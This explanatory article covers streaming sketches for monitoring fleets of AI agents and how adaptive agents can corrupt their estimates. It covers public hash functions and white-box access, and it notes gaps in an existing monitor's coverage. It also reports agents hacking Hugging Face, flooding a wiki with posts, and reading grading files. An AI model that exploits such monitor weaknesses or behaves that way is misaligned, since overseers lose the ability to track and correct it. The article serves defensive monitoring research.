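# Monitoring AI agent activity with streaming summaries that resist manipulation

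## What a streaming summary is and how the standard ones work

A streaming summary is a small data structure that a program uses to estimate facts about a long sequence of events, called a stream, such as how many different items occurred in it or how often one of them did. The program reads each event once, in order, updates the summary, and discards the event. Most of these summaries are called sketches. They use less memory than exact methods but give approximate answers. An exact list of the different items in a stream of a billion events can take gigabytes, while a sketch of about a kilobyte can estimate how many there are to within a few percent.

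Network operators have long made this trade. Landau Feibish, Liu and Rexford (2023) explain why in *Compact Data Structures for Network Telemetry*. A fast switch has to process a packet every few nanoseconds and has too little memory to keep a record of each connection. The older workaround, exporting a sample of packets for later analysis, may keep only one packet in 5,000. Operators can usually accept approximate answers because they mostly want to find the outliers.

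Monitoring many AI agents at once poses a similar problem. An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, running commands or contacting other computers. The person monitoring them may want to know how many hosts an agent has contacted, or which agents make most of the tool calls, without storing every event. But an agent chooses its own events, and it may choose them partly in response to what the monitor does. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) begins with a network example of this feedback. An internet provider's sketch flags a burst of traffic, and the provider rate-limits the addresses behind it. The attacker then spreads the traffic over more connections, so the stream now depends on the sketch's earlier output.

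Whether a small summary of agent activity can stay accurate when an agent shapes that activity depends on where random choices enter into the summary.

### The stream and its statistics

In the standard model, described in *Data Stream Algorithms* (Chakrabarti, 2020), a stream is a sequence $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_T$ of elements from a universe of $n$ possible items, where both $T$ and $n$ are enormous. The aim is to use far less memory than either, ideally on the order of $\log T + \log n$ bits, which is enough to store a handful of items and counters.

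A stream's frequency vector is $f = (f_1, \ldots, f_n)$, where $f_i$ is the number of times item $i$ has occurred so far. Most of the quantities useful for monitoring are functions of this vector, but the program never stores it in full because it doesn't have enough memory.

What counts as an "item" is up to whoever designs the monitor. Suppose the items are hosts, and one agent contacts hosts A, A, B, A, C, B, A, D in that order. The frequencies are 4, 2, 1 and 1. Four quantities then come up again and again:

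- The **distinct count**, $F_0$, is the number of different items, here 4. An agent that suddenly contacts thousands of different hosts may be scanning a network.
- The **second moment**, $F_2$, is the sum of the squared frequencies, here $16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 22$. Eight contacts spread evenly over four hosts would give 16, and eight contacts with one host would give 64, so for a given amount of activity $F_2$ measures how concentrated it is. If the items are the texts of requests, a jump in $F_2$ means that some agent is sending the same request over and over.
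- A **heavy hitter** is an item whose frequency exceeds a set share of the total. If each tool call is an event and the item is the name of the agent that made it, the heavy hitters at 5% are the agents that each make more than a twentieth of all calls. Some methods measure the share against $\sqrt{F_2}$, the length of the frequency vector, instead of the total.
- A **membership test** asks whether an item has occurred at all: has this session token, or this file's fingerprint, turned up before?

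The notation $F_0$, $F_2$ comes from *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments* (Alon, Matias and Szegedy, 1996), which much of the field builds on. The paper defines $F_k$ as the sum of the $k$-th powers of the frequencies, so $F_1$ is the length of the stream.

In an insertion-only stream, the frequencies can only grow. A turnstile stream is more general. Each event is a pair $(i, c)$ that adds $c$ to $f_i$, and $c$ may be negative. For example, the number of open connections goes up by one when an agent opens a connection and down by one when the agent closes it.

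A sketch usually comes with a guarantee that, for a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, its estimate lies within a factor $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For some sketches, the guarantee bounds the additive error instead. The probability is over the algorithm's own random choices. The stream is not assumed to be random, and the guarantee holds for any stream that was fixed before the algorithm made those choices.

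### Counting distinct items with HyperLogLog

An exact distinct count needs a list of every item seen so far, so that the program can tell new items from old ones. *HyperLogLog*, by Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, introduced and analysed an algorithm of the same name that avoids storing this list. It uses a hash function, which turns each item into a random-looking string of bits and always gives the same item the same string. The sketch consists of $m = 2^b$ small registers, all starting at zero. For each event, the program does the following.

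1. Hash the item.
2. Use the first $b$ bits of the result to pick one of the registers.
3. Find the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits, which is one more than the length of the opening run of zeros.
4. If that position is larger than the number in the register, overwrite the register with it.

With 16 registers, for instance, an item whose hash begins 0110 0001 goes to the register with address 0110. The first 1 in the remaining bits is in position 4, so the register changes to 4 if it held 3 but stays the same if it held 6.

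This method can estimate the number of distinct items because long runs of leading zeros are rare in random strings. Half of all random strings begin with 1, a quarter begin with 01, an eighth begin with 001, and the first 1 is in position $k$ or later with probability $2^{1-k}$. A register that holds 7 has therefore probably received something like $2^7 = 128$ different items. Repeats don't affect the estimate, because a repeated item produces the same string and picks the same register, whose value stays the same.

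A single register would give a terrible estimate, since one lucky hash can double it or worse. HyperLogLog combines all $m$ of them with a harmonic mean:

$$E = \frac{\alpha_m m^2}{\sum_{j} 2^{-M_j}}$$

Here $M_j$ is the number in register $j$ and $\alpha_m$ is a constant that corrects a bias (0.673 for 16 registers). If all 16 registers hold 7, the estimate is about 1,378. If an unlikely hash value then raises one register to 20, the estimate rises to about 1,470, an error of 7%. An ordinary average of the values $2^{M_j}$ would have risen from 128 to more than 65,000.

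With $m$ registers, the standard error, meaning the typical relative error, is about $1.04/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many registers. Flajolet and colleagues expect the estimate to fall within one, two and three standard errors of the true count in about 65%, 95% and 99% of cases. With 2,048 registers, the standard error is 2.3%. Five bits per register are enough for counts beyond a billion, so a sketch of this size takes 1,280 bytes, and a monitor could keep one for each of 10,000 agents in about 13 megabytes.

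The formula is inaccurate when the true count is small, which for a single agent may be most of the time. When the estimate is below $\tfrac{5}{2}m$, the program instead counts the registers still at zero, $V$, and returns $m \ln(m/V)$. For example, if 1,900 of an agent's 2,048 registers are still at zero, the estimate is about 154 hosts contacted.

HyperLogLog is also mergeable. Two monitors on different machines can each build a sketch using the same hash function. Taking the larger of the two numbers in each register then produces exactly the sketch that one monitor would have built from both streams.

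### Counting each item with Count-Min and CountSketch

To count the tool calls each agent has made, a program can keep one counter per agent if there are only a few thousand agents. This is impractical for pairs of agents and hosts, or texts of requests, because there are too many distinct items. *An improved data stream summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2005) introduced the Count-Min sketch for such cases. The sketch is a table of counters with $d$ rows and $w$ columns, and each row has its own hash function, which assigns every item to one column. When an item occurs, the program adds one to its counter in each row. To estimate the item's frequency, the program returns the smallest of those $d$ counters.

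For example, suppose a table has two rows, and agent A has made five calls, B two and C one. In the first row, A and B share a column with a counter of 7, and C has its own column with a counter of 1. In the second row, A has its own column with a counter of 5, and B and C share a column with a counter of 3. The estimates for A and C are correct, at $\min(7, 5) = 5$ and $\min(1, 3) = 1$. The estimate for B is $\min(7, 3) = 3$, which is one too high.

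In an insertion-only stream, other items can only add to a counter, so the estimate is never too low. In any one row, another item shares the counter of interest with probability about $1/w$, so the expected excess is at most $F_1/w$, where $F_1$ is the total number of events. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds $k$ times its mean with probability at most $1/k$. With $w = e/\varepsilon$ columns, the excess in a row therefore exceeds $\varepsilon F_1$ with probability at most $1/e$. The minimum exceeds this bound only if every row does, which has probability at most $e^{-d}$, so $d = \ln(1/\delta)$ rows reduce the chance of failure to $\delta$.

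For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, rounding up, this comes to 2,719 columns and 5 rows, or 13,595 counters. At four bytes per counter, the sketch takes about 54 kilobytes, regardless of the number of possible items. Chakrabarti uses the same argument with 2 in place of $e$ and gets 2,000 columns and 7 rows, or 14,000 counters.

If the agents have made a million calls in total, the estimate for a given agent is too high by at most 1,000, with probability at least 99%. An agent that has made 50,000 calls will get an estimate between 50,000 and 51,000, but the estimate is nearly worthless for an agent that has made 40. The 1% chance of a larger error applies to each estimate separately, so a monitor that checks 10,000 agents should expect up to a hundred estimates outside the bound.

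Landau Feibish and colleagues point out that the table does not contain the names of the items. The program can look up the count of an item it already has, but it cannot list the heavy hitters from the table alone. It has to keep a separate list of candidates, for example by checking each item's estimate when the item arrives.

CountSketch, due to Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton, gives each row a second hash function that assigns every item a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$. When an item arrives, the program adds its sign to its counter in each row, instead of adding one. To estimate the item's frequency, the program multiplies each of these counters by the item's sign in that row and takes the median of the results.

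The signs make collisions cancel on average. When A (five calls) and B (two calls) share a counter, the estimate for A is 7 if their signs agree and 3 if they differ. Each case happens half the time, so the mean is 5, the true count. However, an estimate can now be too low as well as too high. With $3/\varepsilon^2$ columns and on the order of $\log(1/\delta)$ rows, the estimate for an item is off by less than $\varepsilon \lVert f \rVert_2$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\lVert f \rVert_2 = \sqrt{F_2}$ is the length of the frequency vector. The bound holds even if the item's own count is left out of $\lVert f \rVert_2$.

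Whether CountSketch beats Count-Min depends on how the activity is spread across agents. Suppose 10,000 agents make 100 calls each and one more agent makes 5,000. Leaving out the busy agent, the total is 1,000,000 and $\lVert f \rVert_2$ is only 10,000. If both sketches have 300 columns, CountSketch's error bound for the busy agent is 1,000 calls, so the agent stands out. Count-Min's bound is about 9,060, nearly twice the number being estimated. When a few items dominate the stream, the two norms are close together, and Count-Min is the better choice because its table is smaller, growing with $1/\varepsilon$ rather than CountSketch's $1/\varepsilon^2$.

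CountSketch works in turnstile streams without change, because the program adds $c$ times the sign. Count-Min takes the minimum, which relies on no table entry being negative. Chakrabarti notes that taking the median instead fixes this, but the estimate can then be too high or too low. Some counting methods for insertion-only streams, such as the Misra–Gries algorithm, use no randomness.

### Estimating the second moment with the AMS sketch

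The AMS sketch, named after Alon and colleagues, uses the random signs on their own, with no table. In its basic form it is a single counter $Z$. At the start the program picks a random sign $s_i$ for each possible item. Each time item $i$ occurs it adds $s_i$ to the counter, so that at any moment

$$Z = \sum_i s_i f_i$$

The estimate of $F_2$ is $Z^2$. Storing a sign for every possible item would use the memory that the summary is meant to save, so the program computes the signs from a short random seed. It is enough for any four of the signs to be independent.

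The estimate is right on average, which we can check using the earlier agent with frequencies 4, 2, 1 and 1, where $F_2$ is 22. If the four signs are $+,+,-,-$, the counter ends at $4 + 2 - 1 - 1 = 4$ and the estimate is 16. With $+,-,+,-$, it ends at 2 and the estimate is 4. If all the signs agree, the estimate is 64. Flipping all four signs doesn't change the square, so the sixteen sign combinations reduce to eight cases, with estimates of 64, 36, 36, 16, 16, 4, 4 and 0. Their average is exactly 22.

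$Z^2$ equals $F_2$ on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Alon and colleagues show that the variance of $Z^2$ is at most $2F_2^2$. Averaging $Z^2$ over $16/\varepsilon^2$ independent counters divides the variance by that number, so by Chebyshev's inequality the average is within a factor $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of $F_2$ with probability at least 7/8. Taking the median of about $2\log(1/\delta)$ such averages reduces the failure probability to $\delta$. For 10% accuracy, each average needs 1,600 counters. That is considerably more than HyperLogLog needs for similar accuracy, but the number of counters does not grow with the stream or the universe, and the size of each counter grows only logarithmically.

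A set of such counters is a linear sketch because it equals a fixed matrix of signs multiplied by the frequency vector. CountSketch and Count-Min are also linear. Linearity lets all three handle deletions, and it lets copies that share their random choices be merged by addition. A monitor can subtract yesterday's AMS sketch from today's to estimate how much an agent's pattern of activity has changed.

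### Testing membership with a Bloom filter

A Bloom filter is an array of bits, all 0 at the start, with a few hash functions that each map an item to one position in the array. To insert an item, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To test an item, it checks the same positions and reports "present" if all of them are 1.

An inserted item always tests as present, because nothing ever sets a bit back to 0. A false positive occurs when other items happen to have set all the bits for an item that was never inserted. With 10 bits per inserted item and 7 hash functions, inserting $N$ items makes $7N$ random picks among $10N$ bits, which leaves a fraction of about $e^{-0.7} \approx 0.497$ of the bits at 0. A little over half the bits are then 1, so the false positive rate is roughly the chance that seven random bits are all 1, which is $0.503^7$, or about 0.8%.

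For a million session tokens, this means 1.25 megabytes, compared with 16 megabytes for the tokens themselves at 16 bytes each. The saving is smaller than with the sketches above because the filter has to grow with the number of items. It needs roughly $N \log(1/\delta)$ bits to hold $N$ items with a false-positive rate of $\delta$ (Musco, 2026, *COMPSCI 514*). The false-positive rate rises quickly when a filter takes in more items than it was designed for. If an array meant for one million tokens receives two million, the same calculation gives a rate of about 14%.

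### Keeping a random sample

The simplest summary is a random sample of the events. The program usually can't pick positions in advance because it doesn't know how long the stream will be, and a monitor's stream has no natural end. Reservoir sampling works without knowing the length. To hold one random event, the program keeps the first, and when the $t$-th event arrives, it replaces the one it holds with probability $1/t$. The $i$-th event enters with probability $1/i$, survives the next step with probability $i/(i+1)$, the one after with probability $(i+1)/(i+2)$, and so on. After $t$ events, the product of these probabilities is $1/t$, the same for every event so far. To hold $k$ events, the program fills $k$ places with the first $k$ events and then admits the $t$-th event with probability $k/t$, overwriting a random place.

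Sampling guarantees apply to proportions. For example, if a sample holds some constant times $1/\varepsilon^2$ events, its median has a rank error of at most $\varepsilon$ times the length of the stream, with high probability. Unlike a sketch made of counters, a sample also contains actual events that a person can read. However, samples usually miss rare events. In a stream of a million events, a single contact with a suspicious host has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000.

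A sample can also estimate $F_2$. Alon and colleagues pick a random event, count the occurrences $r$ of its item from that point on, and return $T(2r - 1)$, which is also right on average. But for a fixed accuracy, this method needs memory that grows like $\sqrt{n}$, while the counter with random signs needs only $\log n$, a bound they called surprising.

### The assumption under all of these guarantees

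Parts of these guarantees hold for every stream, even if an agent can read the hash functions. The other parts hold only with high probability over the random choices.

| Summary | True of every stream | True with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| HyperLogLog | Repeating an item changes nothing | Relative error near $1.04/\sqrt{m}$ |
| Count-Min | Never too low, if frequencies only grow | Too high by at most $\varepsilon F_1$ |
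| CountSketch | No bound on the error | Error below $\varepsilon \lVert f \rVert_2$ |
| AMS sketch | No bound on the error | Relative error at most $\varepsilon$ |
| Bloom filter | Every inserted item tests as present | False positives near the design rate |
| Reservoir sample | Every event in it really occurred | Proportions match the stream |

Everything in the right-hand column rests on one assumption: the stream is independent of the summary's random choices. The AMS proof shows most plainly where it comes in. Alon and colleagues want the expected value of $Z^2$. Expanding the square gives one term for each item and one for each pair of items, and the proof then reads, with the symbols used above,

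$$E[Z^2] = \sum_i f_i^2\, E[s_i^2] + 2\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\, E[s_i]\,E[s_j] = \sum_i f_i^2 = F_2$$

Since $s_i^2$ is always 1, the first sum is $F_2$. Since each sign is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $E[s_i]$ is 0 and the second sum vanishes. This calculation takes the frequencies outside the expectations, which is valid if someone fixed the stream before the program drew its signs, or at least chose it without knowing them. If the frequencies depend on the signs, the pair terms are $2E[f_i f_j s_i s_j]$, which need not be zero.

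The error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an agent contacts 1,000 hosts once each, and all of them have sign $+1$. The true $F_2$ is 1,000, but the counter stands at 1,000 and the estimate is its square, 1,000,000. Such a draw of signs would have probability $2^{-1000}$ if the list of hosts were fixed beforehand, but it may be the normal case if the list depends on the signs. Averaging many counters reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't fix this one, because the agent's choices can depend on all of the counters together.

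The other proofs make the same assumption. The Count-Min proof holds the frequencies fixed and then bounds the probability that the hash functions make items collide. The Bloom filter calculation treats the positions of the tested item as fresh random draws. Flajolet and colleagues state the assumption explicitly by analyzing what they call an ideal multiset, whose hashed values are independent and uniform. Sampling can fail too, because the next event can depend on the last coin flip, even though each flip comes after the event it decides on. Woodruff and Zhou describe a stream of numbers built this way, in which the sample always consists of the smallest numbers in the stream.

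The theorems guarantee that for each stream, most random draws of the hash functions work well. This is weaker than saying that most draws work well for every stream at once, which is generally false. With a million hosts and 2,719 columns, any choice of hash functions has collisions that will cause large errors on some stream. According to Woodruff and Zhou, the analyses of classical streaming algorithms all relied on the weaker guarantee for more than twenty years after the AMS paper.

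An agent can break the assumption without being hostile or knowing that a sketch exists. Suppose a monitor slows an agent down whenever the estimate of $F_2$ for its contacts crosses a threshold, and the agent, trying to finish its task, switches to other hosts whenever its requests become slow. The agent's next contacts then depend on the estimate, which depends on the signs. The frequencies therefore depend on the signs too, so we can no longer take them out of the expectation.

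## How AI agents are monitored now and where summaries could serve

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor agents mainly by having other AI models review what the agents did. Their systems produce alerts and written reports, which work very differently from a sketch.

### Reading nearly everything

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It read each agent's full trajectory, meaning everything the agent saw and did, along with its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

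IT Brief UK reported that by then the system had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is a good sign, but employees can only report what they notice, so we can't tell from this how much misbehaviour both they and the monitor missed.

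A thousand alerts in tens of millions of trajectories is fewer than one in 10,000, so a monitor that read a random 1% of the trajectories would have found only about ten.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety measures, each sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), they estimated that 99.2% of the traffic from internal agents running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, but only 75% to 94% of all agent traffic from the company's strongest models was. When the review began, the monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning training runs.

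The monitor did not read all eligible traffic, because it skipped the steps in which an agent running short of memory condenses what it has so far. METR estimates that this left about a tenth of the eligible Codex traffic unread between May and July, which would put real coverage in those months at about 89%. OpenAI's staff had found the problem before the review and fixed it during the review. A sketch would have the same gaps, because its error bound covers only the events it receives.

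Monitoring can also fail for reasons other than coverage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI said it has since been examining chains of thought much more closely, along with the tools the agents access and the actions they take.

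### Summaries written by a language model

A monitor that reads one trajectory at a time can miss harm that is spread over many. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, called such effects diffuse and gave the example of agents that hire staff. The worst consequences of a bias in these agents might be apparent only when companies' use of them is viewed in aggregate.

Anthropic faced a simpler case in October 2024, when it launched a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks the same either way, so an ordinary classifier, which gives each interaction a score, can't distinguish the two from a single click.

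Anthropic published its answer in February 2025. As Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, explain, the system summarises interactions and then summarises the summaries:

1. A language model reads one interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) and include images. It writes a summary of a few hundred tokens that covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result.
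2. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a report on the overall pattern of use, with an analysis of possible harms and citations to representative interactions.
3. The model also assigns the pattern to a harm tier, using a description of each tier with examples. This classification determines which reports go to a human.
4. The reviewer reads the report. If it does seem to show a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

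To test the first stage, Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions and rated them on a four-point scale. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues say the quality of the second-stage reports is "harder to measure" because they contain more abstract inferences. They write that reviewers found these reports highly reliable in practice, but they give no percentage.

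Anthropic uses Clio to summarise and cluster interactions across many users to find broad patterns, and hierarchical summarisation to examine individual users in more depth.

### How a sketch differs from a written summary

A written summary and a sketch both compress a long record, but only the sketch has a proven bound on its worst-case error. The 96% figure measures how one model did on one set of interactions, and it could be lower for a different kind of interaction or for text written to mislead the summariser. Sumers and colleagues keep their exact prompt secret because of the risk from misleading text. The error bound for a Count-Min sketch holds for every stream fixed in advance.

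The theorem also covers merged summaries, so when a monitor adds two Count-Min tables together, the same $\varepsilon$ applies to the combined total. Written summaries have no similar guarantee. If 4% of a user's interaction summaries are too inaccurate and a report draws on 300 of them, about 12 of its inputs are faulty. It's hard to say how those 12 will affect the conclusion, because they may describe interactions that don't matter or the ones that matter most.

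But a written summary can pick up things that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically cover this. A sketch can only be used to answer the question its designer chose, about the items its designer defined, so it would have counted such an attempt as one more event.

Neither language models nor sketches are automatically safe against an agent that adapts to the monitor. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models that judge an agent's log can miss details and can be misled by text planted in a tool's output. A sketch doesn't interpret text, so the meaning of planted text can't mislead it. Its weak point is the assumption that the stream doesn't depend on the sketch's random choices. Because this assumption is mathematically exact, researchers can prove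 what goes wrong without it and, in some cases, design a sketch that doesn't need it.

### Recording events that a sketch could count

A sketch needs a stream of events, and the agent's own log is a poor source. When an agent runs a script, the log records the command but not the files the script opened or the hosts it contacted. Bühler and colleagues describe an example in which an attacker has tampered with a package of instructions and scripts that the agent uses. One script now uploads the user's private keys, but the agent's log shows only a single successful tool call.

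Their system, AgentSpy, instead works inside an isolated virtual machine, where it records the network traffic and system calls of the agent and every process the agent starts. System calls are requests that programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to a host. In the example, the record shows a program opening the key file and then connecting to an outside host.

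AgentSpy then reduces each run to a frequency vector, stored exactly, which lists the commands, files and hosts the agent used and how many times it used each. To test whether these counts give useful information about behaviour, Bühler and colleagues ran Codex with three models on 77 tasks, three times per task, and compared sets of three runs. In 92.2% of comparisons, the runs in a set from a single task were more alike than those in a set that included runs of another task.

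The counts also revealed behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. Among the tasks where all three runs passed, Bühler and colleagues found that the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the grading files in 7%. A separate set of fixed rules, applied to the system calls, detected four of five attack categories and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. A typical run lasted two to seven minutes, depending on the model, so exact counts were easy to keep.

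*Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring* (Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner, 2026) counts messages between agents instead. The counts are stored in a traffic matrix, which has a row for each sender and a column for each receiver. Each entry is a complex number $v + ui$, where $v$ is the number of messages delivered and $u$ the number that failed, so $40 + 3i$ means 40 delivered and 3 failed. Failures are worth tracking because agents often time out or abandon tasks. Almost all entries are zero, and the software stores only the nonzero ones.

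Tsoukatos and colleagues tried this in a simulator, where one agent directs several others as they explore a grid. If all the others report directly to the directing agent, only the first row and first column of the matrix have entries, so a message between two subordinates stands out. If there is a hierarchy, the matrix shows the chain of command. These examples are idealized and involve only a few agents, and the paper does not measure how often the method would catch an anomaly among real ones.

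A traffic matrix is also a frequency vector, with sender-receiver pairs as its items. It doesn't always need a sketch. If 10,000 agents each contact 50 hosts, there are 500,000 entries to store. At 32 bytes each, they take 16 megabytes, which any server can hold. Sketches become useful when there are far more distinct items, or when the device doing the counting has very little memory.

### Where sketches could serve

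A sketch could, for example, count activity across a whole fleet of agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a case where such a count might have helped. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A monitor that reads one trajectory may detect only a post to a website, but a count of contacts per host across all agents would have risen sharply for that wiki.

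The sketch would have to be large enough, though. If the posts were part of a stream of 100 million contacts, the 54-kilobyte Count-Min table from the earlier example, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, would allow overestimates of up to 100,000, which would hide the wiki completely. A table with a hundred times as many columns takes about 5.4 megabytes and lowers that limit to 1,000. If the monitor starts a new table every 100 million contacts, the estimate for the wiki would rise from at most 1,000 to at least 17,000, with high probability.

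A monitor could also keep a separate sketch for each agent to count the hosts it contacts, but this may not save memory for many agents. A HyperLogLog sketch with 2,048 registers takes 1,280 bytes. An exact list of hosts, at 8 bytes each, is smaller until the agent has contacted 160 different hosts, and many agents may never contact that many. The advantage of the sketch is that it stays the same size even when an agent contacts 100,000 hosts, so no agent can use up the monitor's memory.

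Merging the sketches also shows how much the agents' contacts overlap, which separate counts don't. Suppose 1,000 agents have each contacted 50 hosts. If the merged sketch estimates 600 different hosts, the agents are mostly contacting the same ones, whereas an estimate of 48,000 means there is little overlap.

All of this requires the monitor to know which agent produced each event. Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for agents partly for this kind of reason, and warned that an agent might create sub-agents without anyone being able to tell. That agent's activity would then be spread over several counters. If the monitor knows which sub-agents belong to which agent, it can merge their sketches.

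A third use is to choose what a stronger, more expensive model should read. AI companies already do this with activation probes, which are small classifiers applied to the numbers inside a model while it runs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists such probes as the first layer of the company's system, followed by a model that reviews the activity and two further layers of automated investigation. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that the classifiers check every token the model produces and that the system escalates only anomalies. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described systems that run probes first and then a language model to catch people who misuse a model.

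A sketch could play the same role for an agent's actions, but the direction of its errors would matter. Suppose the monitor sends every agent with more than 5,000 tool calls to review, and counts the calls with a Count-Min sketch that overestimates by at most 1,000. Because the sketch never underestimates, every agent above the threshold goes to review. Some agents with between 4,000 and 5,000 calls are sent too, so the only effect of the errors is extra reading for the reviewers.

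The effect of a Bloom filter's errors depends on what the filter contains. If it holds the fingerprints of files known to be dangerous, it never misses one of them, and a false positive rate of 0.8% means that 8 in every 1,000 harmless files get an unnecessary review. If it instead holds hosts that someone has already reviewed, so that the monitor can skip them, the same rate means that 8 in every 1,000 new hosts get no review.

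Finally, sketches could run inside network equipment, as they already can for ordinary traffic. Packets pass through a switch too quickly for a language model to check each one, and the switch can't read encrypted content, but it can still count pairs of addresses. When a network has many switches, each sees only part of the traffic, and a central monitor can merge their sketches. A packet that passes through two switches counts twice in a merged Count-Min table, but the repeat doesn't affect a merged HyperLogLog sketch, which estimates only the number of distinct items.

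## What an adaptive agent can see and choose

A monitor usually acts on its estimates by blocking an agent, slowing it down or sending its actions for review. The agent can react to any of these responses, and the guarantees for standard sketches don't cover streams that depend on such reactions. A proof that a sketch stays accurate in this setting has to start by specifying what the agent sees and what it can choose.

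### The streaming game

Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, model the problem as a game between a streaming algorithm and an adversary, which is whatever chooses the events. The question is fixed at the start, for example "how many distinct items have there been so far?", and the algorithm has to answer it after every event. In round $t$:

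1. The adversary chooses an event $(a_t, \Delta_t)$, which adds $\Delta_t$ to the frequency of item $a_t$. Its choice can depend on all the earlier events and answers.
2. The algorithm updates its summary and gives an answer $R_t$.
3. The adversary sees $R_t$, and the next round begins.

The adversary wins if even one answer in the $m$ rounds is wrong. Write $g$ for the statistic and $f^{(t)}$ for the frequency vector after $t$ events. The algorithm is adversarially robust if, for every strategy the adversary might use,

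$$|R_t - g(f^{(t)})| \le \varepsilon\,|g(f^{(t)})| \quad \text{for all } t = 1, \ldots, m$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The adversary may have unlimited computing power and may know exactly which algorithm it faces. It doesn't know the algorithm's random choices, except for what the answers reveal.

If the stream is fixed in advance, being right at every step is not much harder than being right once. Suppose there are a million events and we want at most a 1% chance of any error. Each answer can then fail with probability one in 100 million, because the chances of failure add up to at most 1%. Memory typically grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability of a single answer. Lowering $\delta$ from 1% to one in 100 million raises this logarithm from 4.6 to 18.4, so the sketch becomes about four times as large.

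This calculation doesn't work against an adaptive adversary. The usual way to make failure rarer is to run many independent copies of a sketch and take the median. But Sapir (2022) points out in *Adversarially Robust Streaming, Flip-Number and Sketch Switching* that the copies' outputs are no longer independent when the adversary is adaptive, because each copy influences the stream that all the others receive.

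An algorithm that makes no random choices is robust because it is correct on every stream. The Misra–Gries algorithm finds heavy hitters without randomness when the threshold is a share of the total count. For $F_0$ and $F_2$, however, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues note that any non-random algorithm needs memory proportional to the number of possible items, which sketches are meant to avoid.

### How much the adversary knows

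The game above is the black-box version, in which the adversary sees only the answers. Other versions give it less or more:

| Adversary | What it knows when it chooses an event |
|---|---|
| Oblivious | Nothing that depends on the random choices |
| Knows the hash function | The hash function, but perhaps no outputs |
| Black-box | All earlier outputs |
| White-box | The summary's contents and all its random choices so far |

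The standard guarantees cover only the oblivious adversary, whose stream doesn't depend on the monitor's hash function. People often describe it as an adversary that fixes its events in advance, but that isn't quite accurate. An adversary that knows the hash function can write out its whole stream before the monitor starts, and the guarantee still fails.

*Compact Frequency Estimators in Adversarial Environments* (Markelon, Filić and Shrimpton, 2023) treats whether the hash functions are public separately from whether the sketch's contents are public. It reports that RedisBloom, a module of the Redis database, used fixed, public hash functions for its Count-Min sketch. With a public hash function, an adversary can search for items that cause errors in the sketch on its own computer, where the monitor can't observe the search. If the function is private, the adversary has to learn about it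 by interacting with the sketch, which is easier to detect and slow down.

*The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) introduces the white-box model. After each round, the adversary sees the algorithm's whole internal state and the random bits it has just used, but not its future random bits. Hiding information therefore can't protect the algorithm, though some cryptographic constructions still work against an adversary with limited computing power.

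Ajtai and colleagues motivate the model with a central server that sends parts of its state to remote users to save communication. A fleet of monitors could be exposed in a similar way, because their sketches can be merged only if they share hash functions. An agent that broke into one machine could therefore read the hash functions used on all of them.

With a Bloom filter, the adversary may also choose the queries. Clayton, Patton and Shrimpton (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Data Structures in Adversarial Environments* that the usual error bounds assume that both the data and the queries are independent of the structure's randomness. For example, if a filter holds the fingerprints of dangerous files, each file an agent opens is a query, so the agent can choose queries even if it cannot add to the filter.

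### Honest agents adapt too

The adversary in this model need not be hostile. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that we can treat its strategy as a fixed rule that determines the next event from the earlier answers. The agent described earlier, which switches to other hosts when the monitor slows it down, follows such a rule.

Such an agent can accidentally make a sketch's estimate badly wrong. Suppose a monitor keeps a single AMS counter $Z$, estimates $F_2$ as $Z^2$, and briefly delays any request that raises the estimate. An agent makes 10,000 download requests and can use any of ten mirror sites. Whenever the monitor delays a request, the agent moves to the next site on its list.

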